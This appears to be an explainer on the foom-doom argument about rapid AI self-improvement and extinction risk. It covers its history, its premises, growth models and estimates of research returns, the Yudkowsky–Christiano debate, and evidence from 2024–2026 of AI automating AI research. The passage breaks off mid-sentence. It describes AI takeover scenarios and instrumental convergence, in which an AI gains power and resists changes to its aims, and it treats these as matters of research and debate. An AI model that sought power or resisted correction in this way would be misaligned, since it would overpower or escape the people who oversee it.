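# Does the foom-doom argument about rapid AI self-improvement justify extreme policies?

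## What is the foom-doom argument?

The foom-doom argument is about how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. "Foom" is slang for a single AI system's abilities rising from modest to overwhelming within days or months. "Doom" is human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss, which would follow if that system did not share human aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the argument in the 2000s. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented it to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Some people who accept the argument want a worldwide halt to the development of advanced AI, while others want a single authority to control it.

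In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes summarizes the classic scenario. In this scenario, a small team builds a system that runs on very little computing power, a "brain in a box in a basement". The system improves itself, going from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. Unless someone has made a technical breakthrough beforehand, it does not care at all whether humans live or die. The world is much like today's and has made no preparations, and human extinction follows quickly.

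### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Writers differ on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, and Byrnes sets a high standard. His AGI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention.

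The argument also relies on a particular sense of "intelligence". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) usually uses the word to mean the ability to steer the future, efficiently and across many fields, towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue, the program that played chess against Garry Kasparov, could only steer a chessboard towards a win, whereas a human engineer can combine ideas from different fields, such as by studying a beehive and a beaver dam and then designing a dam with a honeycomb structure. On this definition, a more intelligent system is better at getting what it aims at. A hostile review of the 2025 book, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition. That complaint is fair against anyone who moves from "very clever" to "able to overpower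 everyone" without further argument, but the definition itself leaves open how capable any real system will become and what it will aim at.

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its makers did not intend and would reject. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is the accelerating growth in AI ability that this loop may drive. Some authors use the phrase more broadly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, uses it for a century of technological progress in a few years, which need not involve a runaway machine. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and foom is a very fast takeoff confined to one project.

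### What "fast takeoff" runs together

People who argue about whether takeoff will be fast may mean any of three properties. Speed is how long takeoff lasts in calendar time. Discontinuity means that ability skips the intermediate levels, so nobody gets to work with systems slightly weaker than the dangerous one. Concentration means that one project goes through takeoff far ahead of everyone else (a local takeoff), instead of the whole economy going through it together.

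A takeoff could have some of these features without the others. Yudkowsky describes a view, which he tentatively attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, in which AIs gradually take over the world's mental work until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. That growth would be extraordinarily fast, but also continuous and global. A takeoff could also be slower and still local. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think If Not Why*, wrote that a foom lasting two years would support his argument just as well as one lasting a week. If a laboratory published the decisive algorithm on the day it found it, ability might jump everywhere at once, with no single project ahead.

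They also affect one another, as commenters on Yudkowsky's 2008 post pointed out. Hanson said that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the machine. Another commenter added that the longer a foom takes, the more likely it is that a rival AI is emerging elsewhere. A third countered that a system whose growth is accelerating looks unimpressive for most of that growth, so people might not recognise their chance to stop it.

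These distinctions matter a lot for policy. Governments can respond to a takeoff that lasts years in ways they cannot if it lasts a week. But even a slow takeoff could surprise them if it were discontinuous, because they would learn little about the dangerous system from testing weaker ones. And if many projects advanced together, they might restrain one another even if the takeoff were fast.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, shows how easy it is to confuse these properties. Byrnes counts the forecasters as allies because they expect the world to change radically within months. *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares for the magazine Asterisk, cites the same scenario for nearly the opposite purpose, describing several competing AIs that grow more capable over years and give humans plenty of chances to catch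 them. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Byrnes is referring to the speed of the final stretch, and Collier to the gradual progress before it and the number of competitors.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by historical standards. Byrnes associates the smooth takeoff with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and quotes the criterion that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy has never doubled in as little as four years.

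### From Good to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The idea predates the name "foom-doom". I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. An "explosive development in science" would follow, which Good guessed would come in 1978. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

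Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, gave the idea its standard form. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky's quotation of the passage omits this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. Good's paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he did not infer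 from his argument that anyone should stop trying to build one.

According to Collier, Yudkowsky too began as a builder, founding MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to create a superintelligence, and turned to the risks soon afterwards. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated the argument in a long exchange of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.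 Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that effective tools require, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why an AI project should be different. Yudkowsky answered that the difference lay in how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

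*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Collier finds that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat what Yudkowsky blogged mostly between 2005 and 2008, although the technology has changed completely. He was then imagining hand-coded AIs, and he doubted that neural networks, which learn from data and underlie today's systems, would achieve much. Collier also complains that the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences, in the introduction, and does not defend it. Yudkowsky has replied that his case does not depend on fast takeoff.

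Byrnes also departs from the classic scenario, because he does not think that foom requires recursive self-improvement. He expects large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots, to stall short of AGI, and a more brain-like kind of algorithm to reach it. He thinks that once that algorithm does anything impressive, the remaining steps to superintelligence will be easy, and human researchers will complete them within two years at most without any surge in research effort. AI that does AI research would only shorten that period further. He guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

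### The argument in premises

The argument for an extreme policy has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-improvement accelerates: once AI can do AI research, each advance brings the next one sooner.
2. The acceleration is very fast, taking AI from roughly human level to superintelligence in days to months.
3. One project gets it, and pulls so far ahead that its AI could overpower all rivals combined.
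4. The resulting superintelligence is misaligned by default.
5. There is no second try: if the first AI too powerful to stop or correct is misaligned, the loss is permanent.
6. The proposed policy would prevent this at acceptable cost.

Therefore, the world should adopt the policy.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the foom, and premises 4 and 5 make up the doom. The lead in premise 3 is called a decisive strategic advantage. Not every advocate needs every premise. Byrnes argues for a sharp, local takeoff without premise 1, and Yudkowsky's two-year foom fits premise 2 only if the premise is read very loosely.

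Premise 5 is based on a contrast with ordinary engineering, in which people build something, watch it fail and build it better. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Developers can test weaker systems first, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that testing cannot guarantee an AI has taken on the intended values, and that a single misstep could be fatal. Collier replies that the one-shot claim assumes today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn from them. She expects more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. So premise 5 depends on discontinuous progress, which does not follow from the fast progress in premise 2.

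### Why misalignment might be the default

Premise 4 needs an explanation, because nobody intends to build a machine that will kill them. One explanation is based on how modern AIs are trained. Engineers adjust an AI's internal settings until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour once the system is more powerful or its circumstances have changed. Yudkowsky's older explanation, from 2008, is based on self-improvement. In his account, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that alters itself haphazardly. Its values drift until it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserve them, and from then on they are fixed. Of the two explanations, only Yudkowsky's depends on premise 1.

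Yudkowsky's 2013 paper relies on three theses to argue that most wrong aims would be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any aim can go with high intelligence. For example, a machine that correctly predicts which actions would lead to the most paperclips, and acts on those predictions, would be a very capable agent whose only aim is to make paperclips. The complexity of value thesis holds that no short instruction such as "make humans happy" captures what people care about. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most aims give an agent reason to gain power, because matter and energy help with nearly any project, and to resist changes to its aims, because an agent with new aims would stop serving the old ones. A superintelligence could then destroy humanity without malice, by using the matter and energy people depend on for something else.

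Orthogonality, though, is a claim about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which minds a given training method will produce. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a friendly superintelligence should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice". Opponents of premise 4 think that existing methods already give some grounds for hope. Collier points out that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, and that their failures have so far had familiar causes. Chatbots flatter their users, for instance, because flattery keeps people engaged and engagement is profitable. She added in September 2025 that the open hostility shown by an early Microsoft chatbot was extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users. The reviewer in Lawfare is more cautious and treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question that the book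 does not settle.

The two sides agree more about present systems than their conclusions suggest. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes grants that the apparent niceness of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is some evidence in favour of current language models, but he expects their successors to be "egregiously misaligned" barring a conceptual breakthrough. Collier agrees that methods that worked on a small model from 2023 may well fail on far more capable and autonomous ones. They disagree about how closely the dangerous system will resemble the ones people can study now.

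### The unstated premise

Advocates often leave premise 6 unstated, but the danger alone does not justify the policy. Someone could accept premises 1 to 5 and still think that a given measure would fail or do more harm than it prevented. Yudkowsky made the general point in 2013, writing that policies are motivated by differences in expected utility, that is, by how much better things are likely to go with the policy than without it.

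An extreme policy is one that is very costly or hard to reverse, such as a global ban that states back with force, or a single controller of all advanced AI. Calling a policy extreme does not mean it is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of such chips. MIRI has drafted a treaty to accompany their book. Good's proposal for a single machine under the United Nations was an early example of centralised control.

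Collier traces the chip limit to specific beliefs about AI, including that a shortage of hardware will hardly hold back a system that can rewrite its own code. That belief makes a strict limit seem necessary, but if it is true, the limit is also harder to enforce, because inspectors have to look in more places when a dangerous system needs less hardware. Byrnes goes further than most and expects superintelligence to need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train it. He is also broadly pessimistic about existing efforts to delay or regulate AGI. He accepts nearly all of the claims about foom and doom, but he disagrees about premise 6 with the people campaigning for a halt.

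## When would AI self-improvement run away?

Premise 1 is that AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement. Premise 2 is that this takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence in days to months. A simple growth model, of a kind economists use to describe research in general, shows how premise 1 could be true and premise 2 false.

### The feedback loop

Suppose that an AI company has a fixed number of chips and that AI does all of its research. Let A stand for the level of the company's software, meaning how much useful AI work the chips yield. Let R stand for cumulative research effort, which is all the work that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that

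A = R^r

The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. With r = 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good. Because AI does the research, effort builds up in proportion to the level of the software:

dR/dt = cA

where c is a constant. Together, the two equations give the growth rate of the software:

(dA/dt) / A = rc × A^(1 − 1/r)

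If r is above 1, the exponent on the right is positive, so the growth rate rises as the software improves, and A reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. If r equals 1, the exponent is zero and the software grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

Doubling times show why. Suppose r is 1.2. Each doubling of the software takes about 1.78 times as much effort as the one before (2^(1/r)), because researchers find the easy improvements first. But the company now has twice as much AI labour, so the doubling takes only 0.89 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much effort, so even with twice the labour it takes about 1.35 times as long.

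If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 3 days | 16 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. At r = 3, the tenth doubling takes only three days, but all ten take well over a year because the early ones are slow. Even if r grows without limit, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total is just under twice the length of the first doubling, or about 12 months. Acceleration alone therefore does not produce a takeoff of days. To fit ten doublings into a week, the first would have to take about one day at r = 1.2, and no more than three and a half days at any r.

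The model gives some support to people who worry about being surprised, because the warning comes early, while the gains are still unimpressive. At r = 3, the last five of the ten doublings take about six weeks in total. Someone who paid no attention until the software had already improved 32-fold would see it improve another 32-fold in that time.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast the research workforce has grown with how fast the software has improved. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI did this in a 2024 survey of methods for measuring the production of ideas. Their best data came from computer vision, where the computing needed to train a system to a given standard has fallen steadily. They estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision. Results for other kinds of software varied, and the data were imperfect.

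These figures describe human researchers whose supply of chips was growing. A company relying on AI researchers and a fixed number of chips could have a different r. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, start from 1.4 and adjust it in five steps:

1. More efficient training also allows a company to train a more capable model on the same chips, and a more capable model is worth more than extra copies of the old one. This doubles r to 2.8.
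2. Developers also improve models after the main training run, by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools. That brings r to about 4.
3. With a fixed number of chips, researchers can no longer run more experiments each year, which reduces r to about 3.
4. In the past, researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and a fixed stock of chips removes that source of progress. OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch's data. Scaling by that ratio gives about 1.7.
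5. Returns should worsen as the software gets closer to its limits, which leaves r at about 1.2 by the time AI can do all the research.

The final figure depends heavily on the individual steps. It would be roughly 2.1 without the adjustment for hardware scale. If only the adjustment for capability were left out, it would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. An earlier paper by Davidson and Daniel Eth, also for Forethought, argued that returns could be high enough for an intelligence explosion.

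More recent work reaches a similar conclusion, with similar reservations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but adds that this finding relies on limited data and simplified models. On this evidence, r is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1. This modestly supports premise 1 but gives weaker support to premise 2, because the main estimates cluster between 1 and 2.

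### How fast the forecasts are

Davidson and Houlden also forecast how much progress would follow once AI could do all AI research. They imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They then estimate how quickly the software would improve, assuming the company buys no more chips and never pauses for safety checks or legal advice.

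They give the following chances of compressing several years of recent AI progress, counting gains from both hardware and software, into a short period:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which wrote loosely coherent paragraphs. A jump of that size would be alarming if it started from AIs that already match human experts. Davidson and Houlden also consider a jump equal to six years of progress. Using another researcher's rough conversion, they suggest it could turn 30,000 expert-level AIs into 30 million superintelligent ones that think four times as fast as before. They do not expect thirty years of progress in one year unless a major new approach to AI appears.

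These forecasts show much faster progress than the table of doublings above, even though the central value of r is only 1.2, mainly because they start at a higher speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would immediately make progress about eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take about 11 days. Even with no further acceleration, ten doublings would take less than four months.

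So the forecast depends at least as much on this initial jump as on r, and the evidence for the jump is mostly expert guesses. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a software speed-up of about 10 times when asked directly, and 28 times when asked about each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic model gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32. They note that weaker AIs may make many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives, so there might be no sudden jump.

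Another large uncertainty is how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training an AI able to replace researchers would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in learning over a lifetime, so there should be room to improve at least that much. The brain is probably not at the limit either, since people live too short a time to learn from much data and spend only part of their lives studying anything relevant. Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point. In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress then slows.

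In the online comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the authors accepted that the ceiling on software improvement is much more uncertain than the model allows, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The ceiling matters most for these extreme cases because a fast start cannot continue for long if little improvement remains to be made. The model is therefore a reason to take seriously a takeoff lasting months, and it leaves some room for a faster one.

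### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

The simple model includes only the thinking involved in research, but AI researchers also run experiments, which use compute. If a company suddenly had 900 times as much research labour and the same number of chips, most of its AI researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Optimists about self-improvement point out that more labour lets researchers choose experiments more carefully, design them better and test ideas at small scale. Sceptics answer that researchers must still eventually test ideas in large, expensive runs, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones.

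Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so a large enough increase in one can make up for a fixed supply of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the fixed input sets a limit on the whole process. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build σ into a growth model:

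dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here K is research compute, L is research labour from humans and AI, and F combines them into effective research effort. θ is a constant that sets the overall pace, φ describes how the rate of discovery changes as software improves, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. If σ > 1, software growth explodes when φ + λ > 1, or equivalently when r > 1. If σ < 1, it explodes only if φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

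How much extra labour speeds up research depends heavily on σ. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and labour then rises 900-fold while compute stays the same. With σ = 0.5, effective research effort only doubles, and adding more labour cannot raise it further. With σ = 1, effort rises 30-fold, and with σ = 2, about 240-fold. Davidson and Houlden assume σ = 1, so their forecasts would be too fast if labour and compute are strong complements.

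Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, a company should shift heavily towards compute when compute becomes cheap relative to researchers' wages. Compute became much cheaper over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible.

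They then changed one assumption and counted the experiments a company can run near the size of its best model, because useful experiments may have to grow as the leading models do. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

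Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both come from the same 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it keeps the number of large experiments constant throughout the data. The first estimate is doubtful because taking model size into account reversed the result, when it should have made little difference if raw compute were the right measure.

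Davidson and Houlden report that researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario thought they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If they are right, compute matters less than sceptics suppose. But they were imagining a tenfold cut in compute for today's research, and their estimate may not apply to a 900-fold increase in labour, which is much further from anything they have experienced.

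### Other slow steps

Compute is only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labour and data, and distinguishes the compute used for experiments from the compute used to train and run models. Improving one part of the process can speed up the whole only so much. If the steps that take up a tenth of each research cycle don't get faster, the cycle can never run more than ten times as fast, even if every other step becomes instantaneous.

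For example, if a new model takes three months to train, a thousand good ideas in the first week will not produce a better-trained model until the three months are up. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, but ability would then improve less. Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in a version of their model, and their broad conclusion still held. Some improvements, such as better tools or cheaper ways of running an existing model, do not require training a new model from scratch.

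Human labour would be a bottleneck for as long as AI could not do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which AI can contribute more to research. It can become more efficient, doing more of the work it can already do on the same chips, or more capable, taking over tasks that only humans could do before. The paper's model treats research tasks as complements, so efficiency alone cannot cause a runaway. If 10% of tasks always need people, the output of those people limits the total no matter how efficient AI becomes. A runaway also requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could still constrain an explosion that it permits.

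*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports modelling in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottleneck from tasks humans still do, and describes the evidence on compute as mixed. That seems a fair summary of the field. For AI that resembles today's, bottlenecks make a takeoff within days on a fixed set of chips hard to believe, since several things would have to speed up enormously at once. They are weaker evidence against a takeoff over a year or two, which leaves time to build more chips and find ways around the slow steps. If Byrnes is right that a different kind of AI will need very little compute, estimates based on present companies are of little use for predicting its takeoff.

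### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the economics of intelligence drew on chess programs, economic growth and, above all, human evolution. He does not think the recent record of machine learning is the best guide to an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden quote the paper's conclusion that the explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds".

The evolutionary argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Natural selection works by adding a few genes at a time, so the human brain must be a fairly small modification of an ape brain. Yet humans can do things that chimpanzees cannot do even badly, such as building nuclear power stations. Selection favoured ancestors who were good at making hand-axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also do physics. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in the design of a mind can greatly increase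 what it can do across many fields at once. AI developers might stumble on such a change too. They could then make the new mind much larger by adding chips, whereas evolution had no quick way to enlarge brains.

This is good evidence that returns to better design can be very high at some point. In the growth model, r might not change smoothly and could jump when researchers find the right idea. But the evidence gives little information about speed. The change from ape to human took millions of years, and the resulting brains did not speed up evolution the way AI systems would speed up AI research. The evidence also comes from one species, and nobody knows whether AI has a comparable threshold ahead of it or has already passed it gradually.

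### The debate with Christiano

Paul Christiano set out the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length in September 2021. Christiano's central argument is that before there is an AI that is excellent at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and people will already be using that one to speed up research. If some system could foom in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and would have done so first.

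Christiano applied the same reasoning to the point when AI researchers overtake human ones. AI should be progressing at about the human pace then, perhaps doubling its usefulness in a year. To him, Yudkowsky's picture seemed to require AI to contribute almost nothing until it could double its abilities in seconds. Christiano did expect progress to accelerate after AI overtook humans, and he mentioned doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If that pattern continued indefinitely, all the doublings would fit into two years, so even his gradual view ends in very rapid change.

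Yudkowsky replied that small differences in a cause can have enormous effects. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others that may split more atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out, but if it is 1.001 times, the reaction grows exponentially. A reactor might be slightly subcritical only an hour before it becomes critical. Likewise, a mediocre self-improving AI might come only a month or a day before an excellent one.

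The comparison shows why a threshold can exist, but a reactor is fast mainly because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. A round of AI research currently takes far longer. In the growth model, with a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take 58 months at r = 1.01 and 62 months at r = 0.99, so crossing the threshold of r = 1 makes hardly any difference at first. For Yudkowsky's analogy to hold, the rounds must already be very short, or r must jump well above 1.

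Yudkowsky's other reply was that major inventions can come from outside the main industry. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane with a tiny share of the money spent on transport, and no slightly worse aeroplane was already carrying paying passengers. DeepMind's program AlphaGo improved suddenly at Go because few others had put comparable effort into the problem. The decisive AI could similarly be an odd prototype at the edge of a large industry. Christiano agreed that jumps happen in neglected areas, and he attributed AlphaGo's to the move from individual programmers to a large, well-funded team. But he expected that by the time AI became dangerous, companies would be spending so much on it that few areas would remain neglected. Heavy investment in AI since 2021 fits his expectation better than Yudkowsky's, though it does not rule out a breakthrough that the big companies have overlooked.

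The two also argued over Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which governments could hardly miss, since growth was 3 or 4% at the time of the debate. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first, or humanity loses control before any doubling appears in the statistics.

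Yudkowsky expected the second outcome, and he objected that economic output is a poor measure of what AI can do. An AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but regulators would still take years to approve it. It might be able to build houses, but in some places the law would prevent anyone from building them. He thought growth could remain at about 5% a year until the world ends.

The test has a serious weakness as a source of warning, because self-improvement takes place inside AI companies and could accelerate for several years before other industries adopted the results. Such a takeoff would be gradual for the people running the research, yet it would fail Christiano's test. A four-year doubling would be strong evidence for his view, but a government that waited for it might act too late. Christiano thought the pace of AI research itself could be measured, for example by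 how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky doubted this would capture anything important, and their September 2021 conversation ended without a bet.

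## How far has AI sped up its own development?

Premise 1 requires that AI's own contribution makes the next advance arrive sooner. By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at Anthropic, and AI models in general had been improving faster since 2024, but neither fact establishes the premise. AI can do a large share of a company's work without making the results arrive much sooner, and progress can speed up because companies buy more chips or because people have a good idea. The most direct evidence that AI has sped up its own development comes from an outside investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. That evidence supports the premise more strongly than many forecasters had expected, but outsiders cannot fully check it.

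### The acceleration of 2024

One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the method in early 2025 and has since enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks involve software. The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of the results, and the last column below follows from them by arithmetic:

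| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

In January 2026, METR fitted a trend to all its data and found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. Its researchers later corrected the values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since given doubling times of about four months. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The measure therefore became unreliable at about the time AI began to do a substantial share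 of AI research, the period that matters most for premise 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. In a separate analysis, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed to explain the acceleration. They brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

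That timing counts against AI as the cause. Reasoning models came from a change in how people trained AI, and Claude was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. The index also shows no second acceleration across the industry. It rose about 15 points a year after April 2024 in Epoch's data to December 2025, and about 14 points a year since September 2024 in its data to September 2026. But these figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and companies may have better ones in-house.

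### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published more figures than its rivals. In June 2026 it reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. According to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), the share has since passed 90%. Each Anthropic engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but the company cautioned in *When AI builds itself* that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

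In September, Anthropic published an index that covers research more broadly. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing the work more or less from start to finish while humans supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the result depends partly on what those models classify as leading.

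OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, which The Indian Express also notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

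Kirgis and colleagues ran one of the few independent tests, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since, but the results suggest that an AI can carry out a research project well before it can judge which results are worth having.

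In a paper for the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction in October. They found that no AI system disclosed by a company was setting its own research agenda or designing its own successor, and that laboratories do not systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas.

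### Why more code need not mean much faster progress

Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 days for the first part and 20 for the second, so the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast.

The 80% in this example is a share of all the work, whereas Anthropic's 80% is a share of the code. Researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. In July 2026, METR tried to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become, given that they were producing eight times as much code. Outsiders don't know how much faster coding has become or how valuable the extra code is, but the eightfold increase rules out some combinations. If coding had become far faster and extra code were also very valuable, the researchers would have written more than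 eight times as much.

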